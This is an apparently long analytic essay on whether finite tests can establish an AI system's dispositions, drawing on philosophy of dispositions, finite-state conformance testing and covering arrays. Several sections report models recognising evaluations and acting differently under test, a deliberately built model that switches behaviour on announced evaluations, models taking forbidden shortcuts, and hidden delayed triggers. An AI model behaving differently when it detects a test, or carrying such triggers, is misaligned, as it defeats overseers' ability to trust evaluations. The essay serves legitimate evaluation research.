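Suppose there are a million equally weighted ways to drop the block, and it breaks in one of them. On the universal reading, the claim that the block is disposed to survive being dropped is false. On the proportion reading with a threshold of 99.999 per cent, the claim is true, because the block survives 99.9999 per cent of the drops. The proportion reading fits better with how people use words such as "sturdy". It also explains how one vase can be more fragile than another, since the first would break in a larger share of cases. A conditional is either true or false, so it can't capture differences of degree. The proportion reading also explains how one system can be more careful or honest than another, and it makes sense of the comparison between GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor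 over omitted obstacles.

The universal reading is still the right one for some promises. A vandal who knows about the weak corner will make sure the block lands on it, even if the block would survive the other 999,999 drops. Similarly, some users search for prompts that make an AI model misbehave. A company could truthfully call its file assistant careful on the proportion reading and still be unable to promise that it never deletes files without permission.

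The proportion also depends on how much weight each case gets. Suppose another block survives every fall of less than nine metres and breaks in every fall of nine to ten metres. If equal ranges of height up to ten metres get equal weight, it breaks in 10 per cent of cases. If equal ranges of impact speed get equal weight, it breaks in about 5 per cent, because speed is proportional to the square root of height and √0.9 is about 0.95. Nothing about the block determines which figure is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this as a serious difficulty for Manley and Wasserman, particularly since there are infinitely many C-cases to compare. Testers can at least choose weights openly, for instance by how often customers meet each condition.

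Chance causes a further problem. Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* describes an object that has a 99 per cent chance of breaking in every kind of fall. On the usual theory, "it would break" is false for every kind of fall, because it might not. The share of falls in which it would break is therefore zero, although the object is obviously fragile. Vetter's solution is to make each case so specific that it includes everything that happens, including the outcome. The object then breaks in 99 per cent of cases. Manley and Wasserman suggested counting the kinds of fall in which it would probably break. Vetter objects that this needs two thresholds, one for the share of falls and another for the chance of breaking in each.

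A language model may behave differently each time it gets the same prompt, so it is worth measuring both the share of conditions in which a behaviour can occur and how often it occurs in each. Suppose one assistant deletes files every time in 1 per cent of conditions and never in the rest, while another has a 1 per cent chance of deleting files in every condition. Both delete files in 1 per cent of runs. But a customer who learns which conditions are bad for the first assistant can avoid them, and an attacker can seek them out, whereas the second assistant's risk is the same in every condition.

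### How hard a blow?

The more specific phrase "disposed to break if struck" also hides many conditionals. In *Multi-track dispositions*, Vetter (2013) imagines three vases. Ming breaks if struck with a force of at least 5 newtons, the more delicate Meissen breaks at 1 newton, and Amphora is slightly tougher than Ming. All three count as fragile in the same conversation, so a single conditional ought to cover them.

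The conditional would have to specify a force. With a threshold of 0.1 newtons, it is false of Ming, which survives a blow of 2 newtons. With a threshold of 10 newtons, it is true of all three vases but leaves out a blow of 8 newtons, which can break Ming and thereby show its fragility. A threshold of 5 newtons suits Ming, but it excludes some of the blows that break Meissen and makes the conditional false of Amphora. Vetter concludes that any disposition whose stimulus condition comes in degrees needs infinitely many conditionals. She also concludes, more radically, that we should define a disposition by its manifestation alone, so that to be fragile is, roughly, to be able to break easily enough.

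Testers need not go as far as she does, because they still have to choose test conditions. But even a single item on their list, such as a nearly full disk, covers a range of conditions.

### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Most of the interferers so far have been things next to the object, such as a machine or a box, but an AI system may respond to the test itself. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" when a model's behaviour depends on signs that someone is testing it. The word "awareness" may mislead, because a model may respond to an odd phrase or file name without representing it as a sign of a test.

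Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turned the worry into a theorem. Let h be the history of an interaction so far, a the system's next action, and z any further information that the system can observe. A hypothesis θ is a complete account of how the system behaves in all histories. It determines a policy,

π_θ(a | h, z),

which is the probability of action a given h and z. An evaluation E reaches only a finite set of histories, H_E. The evaluation signal, Z(E), is anything observable that carries some information about whether the evaluation is taking place. It could be an explicit announcement or just a habit of formatting.

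If θ* is the true hypothesis about the system, the indistinguishability set I(E, θ*) contains every hypothesis that assigns the same probabilities as θ* to all the records that the evaluation could produce. The theorem assumes that

1. the evaluator observes behaviour only on H_E;
2. some of the hypotheses have policies that depend on z;
3. at least two hypotheses agree on H_E and disagree on other histories.

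Therefore, no test that relies only on behaviour under E can tell those two hypotheses apart. The probability of a test record is the product of the policy's probabilities for each action in it, averaged over the possible signals. If two policies have the same probabilities for each action, every test record is equally probable under both.

The argument depends mostly on the third assumption. The assistant from the first section that deletes files only from "old" folders on nearly full disks already satisfies that assumption without responding to signs of testing. When a system does respond to such signs, more tests may not help. A tester who keeps varying disks and folder names will probably find the bad combination eventually. But if every test carries the same sign and the system misbehaves only when that sign is absent, she can run tests for years without seeing a failure.

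Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent crossing a grid that contains lava. In the 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. In the layouts that represent real use, the guardrails are present only half the time. One policy avoids the lava everywhere, while another takes a risky short cut when it sees too few guardrails. In 100,000 simulated test runs of each policy, the first failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In simulated use, they failed 0.024 and 48.381 per cent of the time. Switching from the universal to the proportion reading would not help a tester, because the test runs greatly underestimate how often the second policy fails in use.

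There is some good news in the mathematics. If the system can learn about its situation only from what it observes, its behaviour cannot differ between testing and use by more than those observations allow. For R, the fact of being in testing or in use, with each equally likely beforehand, Santos-Grueiro derives the bound

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R)).

V is the largest gap between the probability of any kind of behaviour in testing and its probability in use, and I(Z; R) measures how much the observations reveal about R. If they reveal 0.005 nats (a nat is slightly larger than a bit), V is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If they reveal nothing, V is zero. Realistic tests are therefore worth the effort, but measuring how much they reveal is difficult. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for both how reliably models recognise tests and how easily each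 test can be recognised. Even a test that today's models fail to recognise may contain clues that a later model picks up.

Santos-Grueiro also built a small language model, based on Llama-3.2-3B, that switches between two harmless responses depending on whether its instructions announce an evaluation. It chose the intended response every time on prompts it had not seen before. This proves that such a system can exist and that a test containing the announcement would reveal only one of its two responses. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such systems.

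The follow-up experiment provides little evidence about hidden switches that work, because the switch stopped working when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements. The model then gave the intended response in only 459 of 2,880 cases, or 15.9 per cent. He interprets the drop from 100 per cent as uncertainty about which policy is active, but in two-thirds of the cases the model gave neither of the two permitted responses. In the remaining 960 it gave the cautious one 959 times, whichever situation the wording was meant to convey.

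### How often models notice, and whether it matters

Models notice tests, and they seem to be getting better at it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that models more often mentioned that they were being tested after further training. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

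Anthropic has measured evaluation awareness in its Claude models of late 2026. An investigator with access to a model's internal workings reviewed transcripts of simulated sessions, and another model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tested model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts reached that level for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema rightly objects that Anthropic did not say whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The true rates may be higher. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic considers it possible that its models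 recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

A model can notice a test without acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it vary independently. How often a model mentions being tested is therefore a poor measure of how misleading its test results are.

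It is more informative to change only the sign that the model is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that tempted models to take a forbidden short cut. Adding an opening line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task, chosen because the line seemed especially telling. Still, the comparison is direct evidence that the line changed what Fable 5.2 did.

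Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, found a gap in the opposite direction. They tested whether six models respected warnings when acting as agents, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

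The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain part of the gap. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because a warning then looks like a trick to ignore. The researchers did not assign these guesses at random, so harder cases may also have prompted more wrong guesses, and they acknowledge that they matched test cases with real ones only approximately. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that a model will always behave better when it recognises a test.

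Some outside evaluators have decided they can't interpret their own results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions one that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often referred to being tested.

### Mimic, mask or narrower disposition?

Suppose the file assistant spares files whenever it detects signs of a test and deletes them freely otherwise. It resembles a mimic, because the files survive the test even though the assistant has no general disposition to spare them. But the Hater is separate from the dish, while the mechanism that responds to signs of a test is part of the assistant. The assistant is not much like the electro-fink, because its parameters stay the same throughout.

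One could also say that the assistant has a disposition to delete files and that recognising a test masks it. This too places what interferes with the disposition inside the object that has it, and philosophers disagree about whether that is possible. Choi imagines an object with the structure of a fragile glass and another internal property that would remove this structure as soon as anything struck it. He denies that the object is fragile. Others reject his view, and Lewis allowed that one glass could be disposed both to break and not to break when struck, because of two different internal properties. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues that gives some support to the idea of an internal mask. They trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and by adjusting its internal activity they made it behave in the test as it did with real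 users, which looks rather like removing a mask.

The most useful description is the one closest to Choi's and Gundersen's treatment of the packed glass. The assistant has a narrow disposition to spare files when it detects signs of a test, and another to delete them when it doesn't. A tester can accept this without deciding whether a thing can mask its own dispositions. The description also covers OpenAI's six models, which looked worse in tests than they were in use and so can't be described as bad systems imitating good ones. On this description, the successful tests were good evidence for the first disposition, and the company makes a mistake when it reports them as evidence for a general disposition to spare files.

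To find the second disposition, testers need conditions without the signs. Records of real use provide them, but may not include rare situations. Testers can simulate those situations, but Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that even simulations based on real conversations can be recognizable as tests if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. For example, a company might read ten thousand customer sessions without finding one in which a second AI agent passes on a false deletion order. To learn how its assistant would respond to such an order, the company has to stage one, and the assistant may notice that it is staged.

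## When a finite test set is complete

Even if nothing interferes with a test and the system cannot detect it, the test produces a finite record, which normally fits many rules. Nelson Goodman showed this with emeralds in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). In his example, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the second rule implies that any emerald nobody examines before that date is blue.

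Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions mention a date depends on the words one starts with. Let "bleen" apply to things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone raised with these two words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen". Goodman thought that we prefer "green" because people have used it in so many past predictions. That may be reason enough in the case of emeralds, but it helps less with a language model that came out last month. Software can also really behave like grue emeralds. For example, a file assistant that can read the clock could leave the files alone until the end of the year and then delete them.

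Saul Kripke gave the puzzle a more unsettling form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. This person's past answers fit addition, but they also fit an operation that Kripke called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

For 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person makes it true that he meant plus all along. A follower of Ryle might reply that the person was disposed to answer 125. Kripke rejected this, partly because nobody is disposed to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime. He also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes, so being disposed to give an answer doesn't make it correct.

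A tester has an easier job because she only needs to know what a system would do, not what it means. She can find out what it does with 68 + 57 by typing it in. If it answers 125, that rules out quus, but a version of quus with 69 in place of 57 still fits all the answers so far.

### What two points can settle

Two points fix a straight line. Suppose a tester knows that a system's output y depends on its input x in a straight line, and she observes y = 0 at x = 0 and y = 1 at x = 1. Then y = x everywhere, and she can predict the output for an input of a million without trying it. Without the assumption, the rivals come back. The curve

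y = x + c·x(x − 1)

passes through both points whatever the value of c, and at x = 2 it gives 2 + 2c, which could be any number at all. More points don't help. Given observations at x₁, …, xₙ, anyone can take a curve that fits them and add c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ), which is zero at every observed point. So two points are enough for a line, and no number of points is enough for an arbitrary function.

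Two observations can't establish the assumption that the relationship is linear, because any two points lie on some line. Observations also couldn't establish the rule that linked the twenty levels of disk fullness.

A complete test set is a finite test set that every correct system passes and every incorrect system in a stated class fails. The class has the same role as the assumption about the line. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976), a technical report from Virginia Tech, proves that finitely many test inputs can establish that two programs are equivalent if someone can identify a finite set of programs that contains both. This is possible because, for each program in the set that differs from the correct one, a tester can pick an input on which the two differ and test it.

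The report also proves that the expected number of test inputs is at most the logarithm of the number of programs, which for a million programs is about 20 in base 2. Because the bound applies only to the expected number, some cases can require far more tests. Suppose one assistant is flawless and each of a million others deletes files in exactly one condition, a different one for each assistant. Confirming that an assistant is the flawless one requires all million tests, because each test rules out only one faulty assistant. Someone who hides a single trigger in a model creates this kind of case.

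### Three tests for a turnstile

Engineers have worked out complete test sets in most detail for finite-state machines. Such a machine is always in one of finitely many states. Its current state and the input it receives determine its output and next state. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) uses a turnstile as an example. When the turnstile is locked, a push has no effect and a coin unlocks it. When it is unlocked, a push lets the person through, and we can suppose it then locks again.

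In conformance testing, a tester has a specification of this kind and a physical machine or program whose inside she can't see, and she wants to know whether the two behave alike on every possible sequence of inputs. Edward Moore studied what such experiments can reveal in a paper of 1956. M. P. Vasilevskii and later Tsun Chow, in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (1978), independently found what is now called the W-method. It needs several things:

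- a complete specification, with n states;
- a reset that returns the machine to its starting state before each test;
- determinism, so that the same inputs after a reset always give the same outputs;
- a number m such that the machine has at most m states.

The tester then assembles the tests from three parts, as Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, explain. A is a set of input sequences that between them reach every state of the specification. W is a set of sequences that tell any two of its states apart by their outputs. If e = m − n is the number of extra states that the machine might have, the test set is

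A · I^(≤ e+1) · W,

which means that each test is a sequence from A, then up to e + 1 arbitrary inputs, then a sequence from W.

For the turnstile, A contains the empty sequence, which leaves it locked, and a single coin, which unlocks it. W contains just a push, because a push gives different results in the two states. If the tester knows that the machine has no more than two states, then e = 0. After she drops duplicates and tests that are the beginning of longer ones, three remain: push, push; coin, coin, push; and coin, push, push. A two-state machine that passes these three tests, which total eight inputs, behaves like the specified turnstile on every sequence of coins and pushes of any length.

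A turnstile with a third state can pass all three tests and still be faulty. For example, it might work properly except that a third coin in a row locks it again. With e = 1, the W-method would have included the sequence coin, coin, coin, push, which exposes this defect.

### A machine that should always refuse

The simplest specification has a single state, in which the machine refuses every input. Suppose there are k possible inputs and the machine under test has at most m states. Because the specification has no other states to reach or tell apart, the W-method reduces to trying all sequences of up to m inputs. Each shorter sequence is the beginning of a longer one, so the kᵐ sequences of length m are enough.

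To prove this, suppose that a machine with at most m states sometimes fails to refuse, and take a shortest sequence of inputs that makes it do so. If the sequence had more than m inputs, the machine would be in the same state before two of them. A tester could then leave out the inputs between the two visits to that state and get the same failure from a shorter sequence, which is a contradiction. So the failure appears within m inputs, and at least one of the kᵐ tests includes it.

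With two possible inputs, this takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests for m = 10 and 2³⁰, or about 10⁹, for m = 30. At a thousand tests per second, the tests for m = 30 would take about 12 days, and those for m = 50 would take about 36,000 years.

Cleverer test design can't remove this growth. The combination lock, an example Moore already knew, shows why. It is a machine that complies only on the last of m − 1 correct inputs, given in order, and refuses forever after one wrong input. The machine needs only m states, but a test exposes it only if the test's inputs begin with the exact combination. There are kᵐ⁻¹ possible combinations, so a complete test set must contain at least that many tests, which is about 537 million for k = 2 and m = 30.

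Much the same is true of more elaborate specifications. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) reports that the number of tests in the W-method grows at most in proportion to n²·k^(e+1). Doubling the size of the specification therefore multiplies this bound by about four, and each extra state that the machine might have multiplies it by k.

### Where the bound comes from

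A machine with L + 1 states can count its inputs, refuse the first L, and comply with the next one. It passes all kᴸ tests of length L, just as a machine that always refuses would. Vaandrager and Melse use the same idea to show that no finite test set is complete for all finite-state machines, because some machine follows the specification for the length of the longest test and then deviates.

As Vaandrager and Melse point out, each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of its states. Twenty such variables can give more than a million states, enough for a machine to refuse a million times before it complies. A tester can sometimes show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, by finding that many situations in which it responds differently to the same later inputs, but no set of passed tests can establish a maximum. The upper bound m has to come from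 another source, such as a circuit diagram, the source code or the size of the memory.

In practice, according to *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024), testers often assume that the system has at most some fixed number of states more than their model of it. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) says that an upper bound on the number of states is hard to estimate. Vaandrager and Melse consider it "somewhat surprising" that test sets based on such a bound have attracted so much interest, given that a tester who can't see inside the system usually has no sensible way to keep the bound small.

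They propose a different assumption, which limits how far away the extra states are, but not how many there are. Every state of the machine must be within d inputs of a situation that the tester already knows how to reach. For the machine that should always refuse, that situation is the start, so any failure appears within d + 1 inputs. With two possible inputs and d = 9, the 1,024 tests that were complete for machines with ten states are also complete for machines with up to 1,023 states, as long as every state is within nine inputs of the start.

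Vaandrager and Melse prove that several standard methods, including the W-method, are complete in this wider sense, while three other well-known methods are not always complete in this sense. They present this as the solution to a problem that Frederick Hennie posed in 1964, when he asked for practical tests of machines that might have many extra states. For accidental bugs near ordinary use, the assumption is much more plausible than a small m. It does not help with the counting machine, which is designed so that its unusual state takes many inputs to reach, and this is the kind of machine that concerns testers who worry about delayed triggers.

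Whether a finite test set is complete depends on the kind of machine as well as its size. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) shows that for some classes of system, the W-method and two of its relatives can produce incomplete test sets unless the tester uses stricter sequences to tell states apart. If a machine behaves randomly, one run of a test does not reveal everything it might do. Kocsis and colleagues have extended the W-method to non-deterministic automata, which may move to any of several states on the same input. But their theorem compares automata by whether they accept a sequence at all, and a single run may not reveal that.

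### Tests that would prove a program correct

Most programs have no small bound on their number of states. In *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) asked what it would take for a passed test to prove any program correct. They defined two properties of a criterion, which is a rule for deciding which sets of test inputs are good enough. A criterion is reliable if the program passes either all of the sets that meet it or none of them. It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, the program fails at least one set that meets the criterion.

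If a criterion is both reliable and valid, and the program passes one set that meets it, then the program is correct on every input. If the program were incorrect on some input, then by validity it would fail some set that meets the criterion. By reliability, it would then fail every such set, including the one it passed.

An assistant might have a defect that makes it delete files only when the disk is more than 98 per cent full. The criterion "test it once, at any level" is valid, because a tester could pick 99 per cent and find the defect, but it isn't reliable, because she could also pick 50 per cent and miss it. "Test it at 50 per cent" is reliable, because it allows only one test, but it isn't valid. "Test it at 99 per cent" is both, but only someone who knows where the defect lies can tell. Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand pointed out in 1980 that, for any given program, every criterion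 is valid, reliable or both. If a criterion isn't valid, the program passes every test set that meets it, and these consistent results make the criterion reliable. Consistent passes under one criterion may therefore mean that the criterion is invalid.

Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, used a simpler definition, in which a test set is reliable if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect. He proved that no algorithm can produce a reliable finite test set for every program.

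Every program has a finite reliable test set, but no procedure can find one for every program. If a program is wrong somewhere, one input that shows the error is enough, and if it is correct, any set will do. The difficulty is finding the set without already knowing whether the program is correct. For any computation Q, we can write a program that, given a number t, runs Q for t steps and returns a wrong answer only if Q stops at exactly step t. This program is correct if and only if Q never stops. A procedure that found a finite reliable test set for every program would find one for this program, and running those tests would show whether Q ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every computation.

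Howden's theorem concerns procedures that must work for every program, including programs with infinitely many possible inputs and unlimited memory. It leaves open whether some procedure works for a narrower class. Chow explained that, because the general problem is unsolvable, he considered only software control structures that a finite-state machine can model.

### Language models as finite machines

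A language model on its own also belongs to a narrower class. It reads at most a fixed number of tokens, its context window, and its parameters and calculations have finite precision. If the developer turns off random sampling, the model is a function from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of outputs. Howden's theorem doesn't rule out a complete test set for such a function, because testing every input takes a finite number of steps.

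The system can also be described as a finite-state machine whose state is the text in its window. The bound on the number of states should come from outside the tests, and here it does, since the developer knows how long the window is. The assumption that Vaandrager and Melse prefer also holds, because an input of at most 100,000 tokens can produce any possible text in a 100,000-token window. A complete test set for the universal reading therefore exists, but it contains on the order of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ prompts counted earlier, which is too many to run, so it is of no use to anyone who has to decide about a release.

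Switching random choice back on enlarges the set again. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, treats the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, as part of the input. This makes the model deterministic again, but with a 64-bit seed each prompt becomes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different inputs. In practice, rounding can still make replies vary, because the order in which a server adds numbers can slightly change the result and occasionally change a word of the reply.

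Customers usually use a model as part of a larger system. Suppose the file assistant keeps notes from one session to the next. It can count sessions by adding a line to its notes each time, and it could start deleting files in the thousand-and-first. The W-method requires a reset before each test, so a tester wipes the notes every time and only ever sees the assistant's first session. She can instead treat a series of sessions as one long test, but then she has to decide how long the series should be, which is the same problem she had with the counting machine.

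Tools enlarge the system further. An assistant that can search the web may respond to anything anyone publishes, and the length of the context window no longer limits how many states the whole system can be in. Updating the model produces a different machine, so earlier passing results may no longer apply.

In *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, Šprogar (2025) openly substitutes a finite number for an infinite one. His testbed checks twelve requirements that he thinks any generally intelligent system must meet, several of which concern unlimited sets of cases. A parameter called "SimulatedInfinity" is set to 5,000, and the system must succeed in all 5,000 trials of each test that uses random inputs. Some tests use repeating sequences of seven ten-bit inputs. About 4 × 10¹⁴ such sequences are admissible, so 5,000 trials can cover at most one in 84 billion of them.

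One requirement is that every input leaves a permanent trace in the system. Šprogar notes that no system with a fixed amount of memory can satisfy this exactly, and that a pass means only that the test detected no forgetting within its horizon. He also tried to cheat the tests by assembling a learner from ordinary components and adjusting it whenever it failed one. The resulting system passed all twelve tests, but he does not consider it intelligent "in any meaningful sense".

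The experiment illustrates a risk of training a model against its own evaluations. Many different systems can pass a finite set of tests, and this training can produce any of them, whether or not it has the property the tests are meant to detect. Passing the same number of tests is better evidence if the developer never used them to shape the system.

### How far a pass reaches

Mahran's paper sets out what he calls a partition theory of evaluation, in which a test consists of a set S of cases and a rule that determines which replies are acceptable in each. S must contain every input that the evaluator's claim covers, which may be all inputs or a narrower range, and a pass certifies nothing outside that range. His guarantees also require the evaluator to try every case in S. He concedes that this is infeasible in general, and he does not work out how many cases an evaluator would have to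 sample to find a failure.

The theory gets its name from a further limit, which remains even after exhaustive testing. In Mahran's account, every agent, including the evaluator, sorts inputs into classes whose members it cannot tell apart. In his worked example, a judge receives solutions to a problem and looks only at the final answer. Each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible solutions. The system under test is given a solution and has to reply with one that looks the same to the judge, which means one with the same final answer. One system reads both the reasoning and the answer, but always replies with valid reasoning and the same final answer. Another never reads the reasoning and sends identical replies. The judge can try all 20 cases and still not learn which system it is testing. The judge can detect a system that misreads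 8 as 3, because that system gives the same reply to both and the judge can see that one of the replies is wrong.

In general, a system that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can hide them, but a system that misses a distinction the evaluator draws will fail if tested on both of the inputs it can't tell apart, unless it answers at random and gets lucky. Mahran shows that the chance of passing on both inputs this way is at most 1/4. If the evaluator tries each input five times, the chance of passing all ten trials is at most 4⁻⁵, or less than one in a thousand. He concludes that behavioural tests can establish that a system draws a distinction, but can't establish that it lacks one unless the system cooperates. A developer who argues from tests alone that a model can't do something dangerous is therefore assuming that the model tried to do it.

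The file assistant with a backup program is a simpler case of the same limit. A tester who only compares folders could run every session in the condition space and still miss the deletions. In Santos-Grueiro's theorem, the rival systems agree on all the tested histories, while here they behave differently during the tests but the grader can't detect the difference.

Mahran's theory excludes systems that retain anything from one test to the next, so it doesn't cover the assistant with notes. It also requires the evaluator to specify what counts as part of the system. If the system is the bare model, prompts and tool outputs are inputs. If it is the deployed product, including its instructions and tools, changing any of these creates a different system. If a company tests the bare model and makes its promise about the product, it has tested a different system from the one in its promise.

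The company could also restrict the product enough to test every possible input. Suppose it replaces the assistant's text box with a form that offers six commands, four kinds of file and five ranges of free disk space. The model receives only these three choices, the company fixes the random seed and the hardware, and the program wipes the model's memory after each request. The form has 6 × 4 × 5 = 120 possible settings. If the assistant passes all 120 tests, graded from the command log, the results establish the universal reading for the assistant behind the form. The proof no longer holds if the company lets the model read file names, because customers can name their files anything.

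## What coverage designs guarantee

A company can test all 120 settings of a form, but if it adds more choices or brings back the text box, it soon has more combinations than it can run. A coverage design is a rule for choosing finitely many tests so that every item of a stated kind gets at least one test. The items may be pairs of values, cells in a grid or parts of the system.

### Seven tests for twelve factors

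To make a coverage design, a tester lists the factors that might affect the system's behaviour, such as the user's tone, and divides each into values, such as calm and impatient. She decides which values or combinations of values to cover, for instance every pair of values from two different factors. Then she looks for a small set of tests that covers them all.

Suppose she picks three factors for the file assistant, with two values each. They have eight combinations and twelve pairs of values, and four tests cover all twelve pairs:

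| Test | User's tone | Disk | Signs of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | calm | half empty | absent |
| 2 | calm | nearly full | present |
| 3 | impatient | half empty | present |
| 4 | impatient | nearly full | absent |

You can check this by hiding the column for any one of the three factors. The other two columns still show all four possible pairs. Such a table is a covering array, in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. The number t is the array's strength, which is 2 here.

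Now suppose she has twelve two-valued factors: the user's tone, urgency, signs of monitoring, free disk space, the folder's name, the number of files, the length of the session, the language of the request, and whether there is a backup, a second AI agent, a document containing a deletion command or an earlier command that failed. They have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. There are 66 pairs of factors with four pairs of values each, so she has 264 pairs of values to cover. Seven tests are enough. If 1 stands for the value of each factor that seems likelier to cause trouble and 0 for the other, the tests can be:

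1. 0000 0000 0000
2. 0000 1111 1111
3. 1111 0000 1111
4. 0111 0111 0011
5. 1011 1011 1100
6. 1101 1101 0101
7. 1110 1110 1010

*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) describes the construction behind both arrays. The first test sets every factor to 0, so it covers the pair 0, 0 for every two factors. In the other six tests, each factor has its own pattern of four 1s and two 0s. Any two patterns differ but have equally many 1s, so in some test only the first factor is 1 and in another only the second is. Both factors are 1 in at least two tests, because their patterns have eight 1s in total across only six tests.

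The survey also gives a formula for the largest number of two-valued factors that n tests can cover in pairs, which is the number of ways to choose ⌈n/2⌉ things from n − 1. The maximum is 10 factors for six tests and 15 for seven, so twelve factors need seven tests, which matches the survey's table of known sizes. The number of tests needed grows very slowly with the number of factors. Ten tests are enough for 120 factors, and 14 are enough for 1,000.

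### What seven passes prove

If the assistant deletes no files in these seven tests, it follows that it would delete none in any of the 4,096 combinations, provided that:

1. nothing outside the twelve factors affects whether it deletes files;
2. all the situations that count as the same value, such as all nearly full disks, have the same effect;
3. the same settings always give the same result;
4. whenever it deletes files, one or two of the values are enough to make it do so, whatever the others are.

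If the assistant deleted files in some combination, one or two of the values in that combination would be enough to cause the deletion. Some test in the array contains those values, so the assistant would have failed it. The array is therefore a complete test set for the class of systems that meet these assumptions.

If the fourth assumption is false, the proof fails. An assistant that deletes files only when the user is calm, the disk is nearly full and there are no signs of monitoring passes all four tests in the small array. The larger array also misses some combinations of three values. Its twelve factors have 1,760 such combinations, and each test contains 220, so seven tests cover at most 1,540.

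A tester who worries about such combinations can use a stronger array. For twelve two-valued factors, Lawrence and colleagues give these sizes for the smallest possible array:

| Strength | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 48 to 64 |
| 6 | 96 to 128 |

Adding values increases the number of tests needed more than adding factors does. Any t factors with v values each have vᵗ combinations, so an array of strength t needs at least vᵗ tests. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, consider a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values, which gives 10²⁰ combinations. An array of strength 4 needs at least 10,000 tests, and they estimate that about 20,000 would be enough in practice.

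### How many factors a failure needs

The case for low strengths rests on records of real failures. Kuhn and colleagues cite an earlier review of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 of which had enough information to show how many conditions caused the failure. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97 per cent of those 109 flaws, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions. In the bug databases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70 per cent of failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues also examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and again found no failure that needed more than six.

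The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn worked, calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes tests of strength four to six as "effectively exhaustive", but notes that they are not guaranteed to find every defect.

The evidence for stopping at pairs is much weaker. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that pairwise tests could identify 50 to 97 per cent of faults, depending on the study. On NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, pairwise tests of the planning software found over 80 per cent of the bugs in two classes but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

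These records also have a bias that is hard to remove, because they contain only failures that someone noticed and managed to explain. A failure that needs ten conditions seldom happens and is hard to reconstruct. It may never reach a database, or it may be among the 233 recalls that had too little information to be counted. Kuhn and colleagues concede that nobody can know in advance how many factors it will take to trigger a system's failures. They also warn that the method may work less well for software whose behavior depends on sequences of events, as an assistant's behavior does in a long session.

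### Does the rule hold for neural networks?

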